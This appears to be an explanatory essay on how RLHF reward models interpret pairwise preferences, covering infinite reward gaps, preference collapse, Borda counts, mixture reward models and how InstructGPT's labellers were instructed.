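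With larger menus, a starting chatbot that already produces mostly popular answers makes the problem worse. In one of the paper's simulations, 60 percent of people prefer the popular kind of answer, and the starting chatbot produces it 80 percent of the time. On menus of four that contain both kinds, the popular kind fills 66 percent of the places on average, more than its 60 percent share of the votes. Training then leads the chatbot to produce the unpopular kind almost exclusively. Direct preference optimisation fails in the same way.

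Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice from a larger menu into several pairwise choices might help, but warn that this could have its own flaws. If the analyst counts the winner as beating every other answer on the menu, each vote for GPT-3.5 in the Oppenheimer case produces three wins over GPT-4, while each vote for GPT-4 produces only one win over GPT-3.5. With 30 votes for GPT-3.5 and 70 for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 gets 90 wins to GPT-4's 70, which is again 56 percent of the total. The conversion would work if labellers ranked all four answers, because someone who preferred informative answers would then place all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 one.

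Comparing answers in pairs does not protect every training method. Inclusive learning aims to make a chatbot's answers reflect the range of people's preferences, so if 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer, the chatbot should give that kind 60 percent of the time. The method treats an answer's probability as its reward. If there are 10 possible answers of the popular kind and 10 of the other, Xu and colleagues' formula gives the popular kind the intended 60 percent. If there are 10 of the popular kind and 100 of the other, the popular kind gets only 13 percent, because each wording of the less popular kind gets its own share of the probability. The researchers expect this to favour long answers, which can be worded in many more ways than short ones.

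These methods lack a property that voting theorists call independence of clones. As *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains, a voting rule has this property if adding near-copies of a candidate does not change whether the winner comes from the group made up of that candidate and its copies or from outside it. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes that such a rule would also prevent the failure that Xu and colleagues found.

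### Why one comparison produces an unlimited gap

Pairwise training has a different problem, which is that the best-fitting reward gap can be infinite. Suppose a labeller compares answers a and b once and picks a. Let d be the reward of a minus the reward of b. Training minimises −log σ(d), which is 0.31 when d is 1, 0.007 when d is 5, and 0.00005 when d is 10. This loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap minimises it. If the analyst also requires the two rewards to add up to zero, the best-fitting reward is plus infinity for a and minus infinity for b.

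More data of the same kind do not help. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. The best-fitting probability of winning the next game is exactly 1, which again requires an infinite gap. Ford (1957) found the general condition for finite estimates. For every possible division of the options into two groups, each group must have won at least once against the other, so a single comparison is never enough.

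The usual remedy is to penalize large rewards. A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared rewards, and Glickman notes that this is equivalent to finding the most probable rewards under independent normal priors centred on zero. The table shows results for a single comparison with priors of different widths.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Reward of the chosen answer | Reward of the rejected answer | Predicted chance of the same choice next time |
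|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | −0.34 | 66% |
| 3 | 1.03 | −1.03 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.96 | −1.96 | 98% |

Every row uses the same data, so the differences in the estimated strength of preference come entirely from the prior. As in the holiday example, the rejected option's reward is negative only because the prior is centred on zero.

Glickman describes two other remedies that make the prior easier to understand, because both consist of adding imaginary results to the data. In the first, the analyst gives each player a small number δ of extra wins and δ extra losses against every other player. After one real win, the predicted chance of winning again is

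q = (1 + δ) / (1 + 2δ)

The analyst can therefore choose δ by deciding how much one result should count. If a single win should imply a 75 percent chance of winning again, δ is 0.5, and if it should imply a 99 percent chance, δ is 1/98. These imaginary games limit the gaps between players' rewards but do not fix the overall level of the rewards.

The second remedy does fix the level. It adds a phantom player with a strength of zero and gives every real player an equal number of imaginary wins and losses against it. In the holiday example, this would be like pretending that the traveller had chosen between each destination and staying at home, and had picked home half the time. This gives the analyst a zero point, but it is based on choices the traveller never made.

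Reward models face the same problem on a large scale, because most answers in their training data appear in only one comparison. In practice the gaps stay finite, partly because all the scores come from the same network. Widening one gap changes others, and a comparison of similar answers that went the opposite way narrows the gap again. Training also stops after a limited number of steps. The gradient that widens a gap d is proportional to 1 − σ(d), which shrinks quickly as d grows, so in the simplest case the gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained their reward models for 150 steps.

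These limits do not always prevent overconfidence. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes near-certain predicted preferences as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. It proposes a penalty for moving too far from a prior distribution, which guarantees that the best fit has a finite gap. In all these cases, the gap after one comparison depends on the penalty, the network or the stopping point as well as on the labeller. A large gap is therefore not good evidence that the labeller strongly disliked the rejected answer.

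### How a reward model generalises to new answers

Comparisons also provide no direct evidence about answers that no labeller has seen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry models and direct preference optimisation identify reward differences only within the range the comparisons cover. Beyond that range, the scores depend on which answers the network treats as similar.

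A typical reward model starts as a language model, which turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, its hidden representation. A final layer multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds them up to give the score. Suppose training adjusts only those weights. After one step on a comparison in which a beat b, the score of any other answer c changes in proportion to

h(c)·h(a) − h(c)·h(b)

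Here h(c) is the hidden representation of c, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results, which measures how much they overlap. An answer's score therefore rises if it resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one, and falls if it resembles the rejected one more. This has the same form as the earlier result for a mountain cabin, whose expected reward depended on its correlation with the lake minus its correlation with the city. The overlaps between representations act as the correlations in a prior, although they come from the language model's earlier training rather than a study of people's tastes.

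The logit formula assumes that one person's departures from the average reward are independent of each other. This is compatible with the network linking the average rewards of similar answers. A labeller's choice can therefore change the scores that everyone's answers receive without the model learning anything specific to that labeller.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show how much this can depend on a small design choice. They compared the usual kind of reward model, which they call explicit, with the implicit kind used in direct preference optimisation. An implicit reward model computes the reward as β ln(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)), where π is the chatbot's probability of giving answer a to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. It has no final scoring layer. Both kinds can start from the same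 language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss.

Explicit and implicit reward models generalise differently. Razin and colleagues show that an explicit model generalises mainly through hidden representations, while an implicit model depends more on the exact words or word fragments in an answer. When training raises the implicit reward of one answer, the reward of a paraphrase may stay the same or even fall. In effect, an explicit model builds in the assumption that people who like an answer will like another with the same meaning. This assumption is only weak in an implicit model.

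The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences, starting from six language models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Explicit models were more accurate on new answers of the same kind and on paraphrased or translated answers. Implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and programming, so neither assumption was best in every test.

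They also tested another explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The test used a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit model, but the implicit model could not produce a single correct route. Learning to recognise good answers evidently did not require learning to produce them.

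A reward model can also learn to ignore the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that training succeeds as long as the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair grows. Since different comparisons usually involve different answers, the model can widen these gaps by learning which answers tend to win, whatever the prompt. When the researchers took a high-performing reward model and replaced the prompts in its training data with unrelated ones, the gaps stayed close to their original values.

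A model like this treats a preference that depended on the situation as a general one. An observer would make the same mistake by seeing someone choose a lake for a quiet week with a baby and concluding that they would also choose a lake for a weekend of museums. To correct this, Mao and colleagues estimate how much of each gap would remain if the prompt were unknown, and train first on the comparisons where that part is small. They report that the resulting reward models generalise better than strong alternatives on standard tests.

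## What happens when many people's choices are pooled

A reward model usually learns from the pooled choices of many labellers, with no record of who made which choice. Pooling makes a rejected option even harder to interpret. Suppose 60 percent of a group of travellers choose the lake and 40 percent choose the city. The group may contain two camps, one that likes only lakes and a smaller one that likes only cities. Or everyone may like both but slightly prefer the lake, with passing circumstances deciding each booking. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry model gives the same reward gap between the lake and the city, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

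In the table, members of the two camps always choose their favourite, while the travellers who lean slightly follow the logit model.

| | Two camps | Everyone leans slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the lake | 4 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 4 |
| Reward of the city | 0 for 60%, 4 for 40% | 3.59 |
| Share choosing the lake | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted reward gap | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Average reward if everyone goes to the lake | 2.4 | 4 |
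| Average reward if everyone goes to the city | 1.6 | 3.59 |
| Average reward if each person gets their usual favourite | 4 | 4 |

An AI system should treat these groups differently. If users fall into two camps, each member of the minority loses 4 points when everyone gets the majority answer. The system should try to find out which camp a user belongs to, by asking or looking for clues in the request, or give an answer that serves both, such as a short reply followed by the details. If everyone has only a slight preference, a clarifying question mostly wastes the user's time, and even the less popular answer is only 0.41 points worse.

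### Reading a large majority as a large difference

People often treat the size of a majority as a measure of how much better the winner is. *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B, A Must Be Much Better than B* (Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau, 2024) compares this intuition with a calculation. Suppose people rate two products from 1 to 10, and every pair of unequal ratings is equally likely. On average, people then rate the product they prefer 3.67 points higher than the other. If a share p of people prefer A, the expected difference between the average ratings is 3.67 × (2p − 1).

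| Share preferring A | Expected difference in average rating | Bradley–Terry reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.93 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 3.59 | 4.60 |
| 100% | 3.67 | Infinite |

The two columns use different units and also grow at different rates. Between a 60 percent and a 99 percent majority, the rating difference becomes about 5 times as large and the Bradley–Terry gap about 11 times as large. The rating calculation assumes that people differ from one another and choose without error, so a unanimous vote means only that each person likes A at least a little more. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone has the same rewards and that disagreement comes from random disturbances, so a near-unanimous vote requires a gap large enough that the disturbances hardly ever reverse it.

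Overton and colleagues checked the calculation against real ratings of jokes, beers and films, including more than 150,000 pairs of beers and films. They found average differences close to the predicted ones, then ran seven preregistered experiments on what people infer from a majority.

In the first, 86 master's students on a data analytics course learned that either 60 or 90 percent of tasters had rated wine A above wine B on a six-point scale. The students picked the difference between the average ratings that they thought most likely, and a correct answer gave them a chance of winning 25 euros. The researchers counted "about 0–1 point" as correct in both cases. Among students who saw the smaller majority, 75 percent chose a larger difference, as did 93 percent of those who saw the larger majority. The second figure probably overstates the error, because the calculation above gives an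 expected difference of 1.87 points for a 90 percent majority, which makes "1–2 points" a reasonable answer. Still, 64 percent of these students chose something larger than that.

The third experiment is better evidence, because it compared people's beliefs with actual ratings. Its 200 participants learned that 94 percent of users of a beer website had rated one beer above another, and then estimated how 100 users' rating differences would be distributed. Ninety-four percent of participants overestimated the average difference. They put too few users at small differences and too many at the largest. A 74 percent majority for a different pair of beers led to the same error. In a fourth experiment, the share of participants who overestimated the average fell from 95 to 61 percent when they first saw the true distribution for an evenly divided pair.

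People made this error even when they knew the subject. Football fans who learned that 62 percent of experts favoured one team in a Super Bowl guessed that the experts' average predicted winning margin was 13 points, when it was about 1. People who had read and rated two jokes themselves still overestimated how much funnier other people had found the more popular one.

The way a seller presents preferences can therefore change what people buy. In the hotel experiment, 76 percent of participants chose a $125 room over a $98 one after learning that 70 percent of guests had rated the more expensive hotel higher. Only 42 percent chose it after learning that it had an average rating of 87 out of 100 and the cheaper hotel had 75. Overton and colleagues attribute this to people overestimating the difference in ratings behind the majority. But participants who saw the average ratings also learned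 that the cheaper hotel was good. Some of those who saw only the vote share may have chosen the more expensive hotel because they assumed that guests disliked the other one.

The calculation has an important exception, which Overton and colleagues call a love–hate relationship. If people fall into two camps, with 90 percent rating A at 9 and B at 1 and the rest doing the reverse, the average difference is 6.4 points, more than twice the 2.93 in the table. Someone with good grounds for an exclusive prior could therefore reasonably infer a large difference from a large majority. The researchers, however, attribute the error to people not realising how many more ways there are for two ratings to be close than far apart.

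### How training enlarges a small majority

When developers train a chatbot to earn high rewards, a weight β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the original model. For two answers a and b, the best solution has the odds

π(a)/π(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of an answer and π is the trained chatbot's. If the original model gives both answers equally often, the first factor is 1. With a reward gap of 0.41 and a β of 0.1, the second factor is about 58, so the chatbot gives the majority answer 98 percent of the time.

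The second factor equals (0.6/0.4) raised to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes the result as raising the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. The table shows how often the trained chatbot gives an answer that 60 percent of labellers prefer.

| Penalty weight β | Original model gives it 50% of the time | Original model gives it 10% of the time | Original model gives it 1% of the time |
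|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% | 37% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The chatbot reproduces the 60/40 split only in the top left cell. In the other cells, it exaggerates the majority, keeps the original model's bias against the majority answer, or does some of each. The result is the same whether the labellers formed two camps or all leaned slightly towards the majority answer. A chatbot that almost always gives the majority answer does little harm if everyone leans slightly towards it, but if there are two camps, 40 percent of users almost never get the answer they like.

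In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme version "preference collapse", in which the chatbot virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute this mainly to the original model. If that model almost never gives one of the answers, even a reward model that perfectly represents people's preferences will not correct the imbalance. They also note that a low β makes the problem worse.

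Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompts with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see how lopsided original models are. The original model often gave one answer in a pair a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

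That explanation also limits what the measurement shows about minority views. A chatbot can express one opinion in thousands of ways, so the exact wording of a long answer may be very improbable even if the chatbot often gives answers with the same meaning. We therefore cannot tell from the odds between two particular texts how often it expresses either opinion.

### Matching the split

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with one that does not refer to the original model. Training then maximises the average of

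r(a) − ln π(a)

The second term rewards the chatbot for varying its answers. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(a)), which is the logit formula. A reward gap of 0.41 between two answers therefore produces a 60/40 split.

This method produced unnatural text when used directly, because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the original model no longer kept the chatbot away from them. One answer was the word "thank" repeated over and over. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to answers to which the original model gave a high enough probability, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

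The measure of success was the divergence between the chatbot's preferences within pairs of answers and the reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match. The modified method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For Llama, it also more than doubled the average length of an answer, from 108 to 254, and lowered a measure of the answers' overall diversity from 1.05 to 0.79.

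Giving each answer as often as people prefer it also does not ensure that each user gets the one they prefer. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer another. A chatbot that gives the majority answer 98 percent of the time gives about 60 percent of users the answer they prefer. One that gives it 60 percent of the time does so for 52 percent of users (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The minority's chance of getting its preferred answer rises from 2 to 40 percent, but the majority's falls from 98 to 60 percent. That may be fairer, and it lets someone who asks repeatedly see both answers, but finding out what each user wants would serve both groups better.

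Later papers disagree about the cause of the collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says it happens without the penalty, when the chatbot gives only the answer with the highest reward. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly notes that the reward does not measure diversity and that developers add the penalty to preserve some of it, but also cites Wang and colleagues (2023), who attribute the loss to the penalty. Both accounts are consistent with the formula for the odds, because a weak penalty exaggerates small reward gaps and a strong one preserves any imbalance in the original model.

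*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers rewards that combine several criteria, such as helpfulness and style. When β is small, training concentrates the chatbot's output on the answers that are best under one set of weights, which makes it worse for anyone who would weight the criteria differently. The paper compares this with choosing among answers after training, using the weights for the case at hand. Choosing afterwards suits a population divided into groups that weight the criteria differently, provided the system can learn the user's weights.

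### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions the labeller followed. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly spread over all pairs of options, and a model flexible enough to give each option any reward.

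Suppose 60 percent of travellers rank the lake first, the city second and a desert tour third. The other 40 percent rank the city first, the desert tour second and the lake third.

| Option | Share preferring it to the lake | Share preferring it to the city | Share preferring it to the desert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| City | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Desert | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

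A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives the city a reward 0.31 higher than the lake's, although 60 percent of travellers prefer the lake. If the data included only the lake and the city, the lake's reward would be 0.41 higher. Adding the desert, which nobody ranks first, reverses the order because the city always beats it and the lake only sometimes does.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how strongly people feel. If each step down a traveller's ranking lowers the reward by 1 point, the average rewards are 1.4 for the city and 1.2 for the lake, so the city is better for the group. But if the lake is worth 10 points to those who rank it first and the other rewards stay the same, the lake's average rises to 6. The comparisons are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons with hidden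 context, even with unlimited data.

They do find that the order is right if people's departures from the average reward are independent across options and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for each option. A population in which everyone leans slightly the same way, with ordinary random variation, meets this condition. A population split into two camps doesn't meet it, because a traveller who likes the lake more than average likes the city less than average.

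Their main example shows how a minority's strong interest can lose. A company trains a chatbot to advise American students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers the reward by 1 point for 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20 percent. Including it then benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but its fitted reward is 1.39 lower than the fitted reward for leaving it out, because four in five comparisons go against it.

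Borda counts also give labellers a reason to misreport. If the travellers who love lakes all claimed to prefer the desert to the city, the city's average would fall from 70 to 40 percent and the desert's would rise to 50 percent. The lake, still at 60 percent, would then win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. They tested this on a public data set from Anthropic in which labellers chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the rest. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

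| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons, single reward | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons, single reward | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of rewards, judged by a low value in the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In a model trained on both kinds of comparison pooled together, helpfulness often outweighed harm. Judging each answer by a low value in its predicted range almost halved these failures and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The improvement came from this cautious scoring, because the same model without it scored the harmful answer higher 32.1 percent of the time.

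A single 60/40 split is still ambiguous when rewards are modeled as ranges. As in the correlated probit model, a small difference in average reward with narrow ranges fits the split as well as a large difference with wide ranges.

### Reward models for several groups

A mixture reward model fits several reward functions and estimates a weight for each. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that if the population consists of groups with different rewards, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that remains however flexible its reward function is. This error grows as the groups differ more.

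The method has two stages. The first trains several reward functions on ordinary comparisons, with weights that depend on the prompt. The second adjusts those weights using 50 examples per criterion, each with context such as a statement that the user cares most about scientific rigour. The first stage also needs a prior. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and a penalty pulls their weights towards equality so that no group dominates. The penalty favours groups of similar size before the model is trained on any comparisons.

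The table gives the share of test comparisons that each model predicted correctly, averaged over the criteria. HelpSteer2 has ratings on five criteria, including helpfulness and verbosity, while RPR has nine, including humour and factual accuracy. Preference-700K is a larger collection of comparisons from many sources. The fixed mixture combines several reward functions using weights that do not depend on the prompt or the context.

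| Trained on | Tested on | Single reward | Fixed mixture | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

MiCRo outperformed a single reward in every row, by about 1 to 16 percentage points. The largest gain partly reflects a weak baseline, since a single reward trained on RPR did much worse on RPR than single rewards trained on the other two data sets. Shen and colleagues had removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed, leaving a small data set full of conflicts that one reward function could not fit. The fixed mixture did slightly worse than a single reward in two of the four rows, so having several reward functions helps little unless the system can identify which one applies.

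Averages can also hide losses. On HelpSteer2, MiCRo predicted helpfulness judgments better than the single reward did, but verbosity judgments worse. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), which studies groups of different sizes, reports scores for the minority and the majority separately, so that a loss for either group is visible.

Each "group" in the MiCRo tests is a rating criterion rather than a set of people. The results show that a system can use a stated criterion to choose among reward functions, which is useful when users say what they want. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that few public data sets contain rich information about users, and that people often reveal what they want only indirectly, over a conversation or through their behaviour.

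## Why a labeller's choice is not a consumer's choice

A reward model learns from labels much as an observer learns about a traveller from a booking. But a rejection means something different in the two cases, because the traveller picks a holiday for themselves, while a labeller usually picks the better answer to a question someone else asked.

Companies seldom publish enough about their labelling for others to examine the difference. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that people outside a laboratory normally never see its labellers' instructions. An exception is InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired and managed its labellers, and OpenAI also published the labellers' instructions. The instructions later went offline, but Lambert recovered a copy.

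### A booking and a label compared

The table compares a holiday booking with two kinds of preference data: the labels for InstructGPT, and the choices users make when some chatbots offer them two answers to their own question.

| | Traveller booking a holiday | Labeller for InstructGPT | Chatbot user comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose need the choice serves | The traveller's | Usually a customer's | The user's |
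| Who lives with the result | The traveller | Customers and later users | The user |
| What sets the standard | Taste and budget | Written instructions, then the labeller's judgment | The user's view at that moment |
| Who wrote the request | The traveller | Customers for about 80% of prompts, labellers for the rest | The user |
| Whether the chooser can decline | Yes, by staying at home | Only by skipping an unclear task or recording a tie | Yes, by ignoring the question |
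| Whether earlier choices matter | Yes, the traveller may want a change | Little, because the tasks come from many customers | Yes, especially within a conversation |

A traveller has to stay in the hotel they book, but a labeller doesn't have to use the answer they pick. The labeller's reason to be careful is to get and keep the job. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for selecting labellers. A candidate could therefore do well by predicting what the researchers would pick, whether or not a customer would pick the same answer.

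Labellers also had to guess what the customer meant. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to do their best to infer the customer's intention and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Labellers marked about 8 percent of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. They could see only the text of the prompt, not where the customer planned to use the answer.

A traveller choosing between a lake and a city can stay at home if neither appeals, which gives the observer a natural zero point, but a labeller who finds every answer poor still has to rank them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and OpenAI fitted the reward model to the resulting pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero. A negative score therefore meant that the model rated an answer below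 the average labeller-written answer, not that anyone disliked it or would rather have had no answer.

A tie is evidence that the gap between two answers is small. OpenAI let labellers record ties but dropped them before fitting the reward model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* notes that preference data sets rarely allow for indifference, because ties seem to convey nothing useful. Dropping ties makes a mostly indifferent group look as if it has a clear preference. Suppose 30 percent of labellers prefer answer A, 10 percent prefer B and 60 percent call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 75 percent of the time and its fitted reward is 1.10 higher than B's. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, A wins 60 percent of the time and the gap is 0.41.

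A consumer's choice can also depend on what they chose before. A traveller who enjoyed a lake in June may want a city in September. Labels seldom capture this desire for variety, because one task has little to do with the next. They may instead reflect the labeller's boredom, since a stock phrase that a customer sees once could irritate someone who has read it fifty times that week. When OpenAI surveyed its labellers, 6 of the 19 who replied said they found the work repetitive.

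### What OpenAI asked its labellers to do

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Being helpful included "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", and not rambling. But for most tasks, OpenAI told labellers that "being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful".

An answer could break these rules and still be what the customer wanted. In one of OpenAI's examples, the customer asks for a polite reply to an email, and the answer should not invent facts such as "I can't make it this time, but am free next weekend". A customer who really was busy this weekend and free the next might like that reply best, but a labeller who followed the instructions would mark it down. The reward model would then give the answer a lower score, just as it would if the customer had disliked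 it.

A change in the rules can reverse a labeller's preference. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose one answer is 1 point more helpful than another but 1 point less truthful, and labellers give double weight to whichever quality comes first. The more helpful answer's reward minus the other's is 2 − 1 = 1 under the training rules and 1 − 2 = −1 under the evaluation rules. By the logit formula, the same labeller would pick the more helpful answer 73 percent of the time in training and 27 percent of the time in evaluation.

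Instructions to labellers can also have side effects. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model knew. The labellers may have favoured cautious answers, and the reward model would then have learned to favour them too. An observer who took those labels for ordinary preferences would conclude that people prefer hedged answers.

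For borderline cases, the instructions told labellers to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". This puts the labeller in the customer's place, so the labeller's own preferences can decide cases that the rules don't settle. Lambert lists whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values as an open question about preference data.

In a study reported in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to coding prompts on behalf of a described persona, and the researchers explicitly told them not to judge correctness. An annotator could therefore properly prefer a clear, friendly answer that contained a bug, even though InstructGPT's labellers would have had good reason to reject that answer. Two sets of "human preferences" can thus disagree solely because the annotators were given different instructions.

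### When the labeller is an observer

A labeller who judges for a customer must infer that person's tastes from a few lines of text. Participants faced a similar task when they predicted Joe's holidays, and a third of those who knew about his lake trip predicted that he disliked cities. If labellers reason in the same way, their labels will reflect a narrow view of users before anyone fits a reward model. This is a hypothesis drawn from research on consumers, and none of the labelling studies discussed here tested it directly.

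Suppose a user writes that they loved a week at a lake and asks for three ideas for next year. Answer A lists three lakes, while answer B lists two lakes and a city. Ninety percent of the users who might send this message would prefer B. If all these users made the comparison themselves, B's fitted reward would exceed A's by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If labellers choose instead, those who assume that a lake lover dislikes cities pick A, and the rest pick B. The table shows the result.

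| Labellers who assume that a lake lover dislikes cities | Share of labels for B | Reward of B minus reward of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 33% | 67% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.41 |

If a third of labellers make the assumption, as in the study of Joe, the mixed list still gets the higher reward, but the fitted gap is only about a third of what users' own choices would give. The wrong list gets the higher reward only if most labellers make the error, so a modest bias would be easy to miss.

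Labels can misrepresent users even if every labeller knows exactly how common each preference is. Labellers who know that 90 percent of these users prefer B, but can't tell which kind of user wrote the message, should all choose B every time. The labels are then unanimous and don't show that one user in ten wanted only lakes. A 60/40 split among users would produce the same labels. When people choose for themselves, the share of choices reflects how many prefer each option, but when they guess for a stranger, it reflects how many labellers agree on the best guess. Labels can therefore exaggerate a majority before training enlarges it further.

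To test for a narrow view directly, researchers would need users' choices as well as labellers' guesses. Users would write prompts and privately compare several answers, some going beyond the tastes mentioned in the prompt. Labellers would see the same prompts and answers and choose on the users' behalf. If they held a narrow view, they would pick the more varied answers less often than the users did, mainly when the prompt revealed a taste. The labellers should also choose for themselves. If they picked varied answers for themselves but not for users, the error would come from their beliefs about users, not their own tastes.

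In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators judged whether facts about a user were relevant to a prompt. Across 3,973 combinations of fact and prompt, they marked about 20 percent as relevant on average, while AI judges marked 40 to 60 percent. Outside judges can evidently disagree a great deal about which parts of someone's history matter to a request. But neither figure reflects the users' own judgment, so the comparison does not show whether the annotators overlooked relevant facts or the AI judges marked irrelevant ones as relevant.

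### Which findings about consumers apply to labellers

The menu matters as much for a labeller's choice as for a consumer's, because both involve comparing the options on it. Labellers who rank many answers at once also see the whole menu, which should help them take it into account.

The tendency to assume that other people have narrow tastes could affect how labellers judge responses to requests that depend on taste, such as those for recipes, travel ideas or a tone of voice, but it matters little when they judge whether a sum is correct. Labellers may also project, reading their own reasons into someone else's choice, especially when the instructions ask what they would rather receive.

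Paying labellers does not guarantee that they will avoid these errors, since a bonus for accuracy did not correct people's predictions about films. But InstructGPT's labellers also had training, detailed instructions and a shared chat room where researchers answered their questions, none of which was part of the film experiment. This help could correct a labeller's narrow view of users, but it could also spread such a view if the researchers held it, because the labellers were learning from the researchers and not from the customers.

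Findings about satisfaction don't carry over to labellers so easily. Diners liked a dish more when they had picked it from six options than from two, but a labeller doesn't go on to use the chosen answer. There is also little reason to expect a labeller to see a choice made under instructions as self-expression. Labellers also pay nothing for either answer, whereas a traveller may reject a city hotel because it costs too much.

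### Who the labellers are and how far they agree

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the group did not represent everyone who would use the models.

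The customers who wrote the prompts were not representative either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Many customers were also building products for other people, whose interests could differ from the customers' own. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants users to spend as long as possible on a platform. Even if the labellers had agreed perfectly with the customers, the answers might not have served these end users.

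The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI had not screened and whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because different patterns of preference can produce the same rate of agreement. If every pair of answers divided labellers in the same proportion, 72.6 percent agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. But labellers would agree just as often if they were unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly divided, with no favourite, on the other 55 percent.

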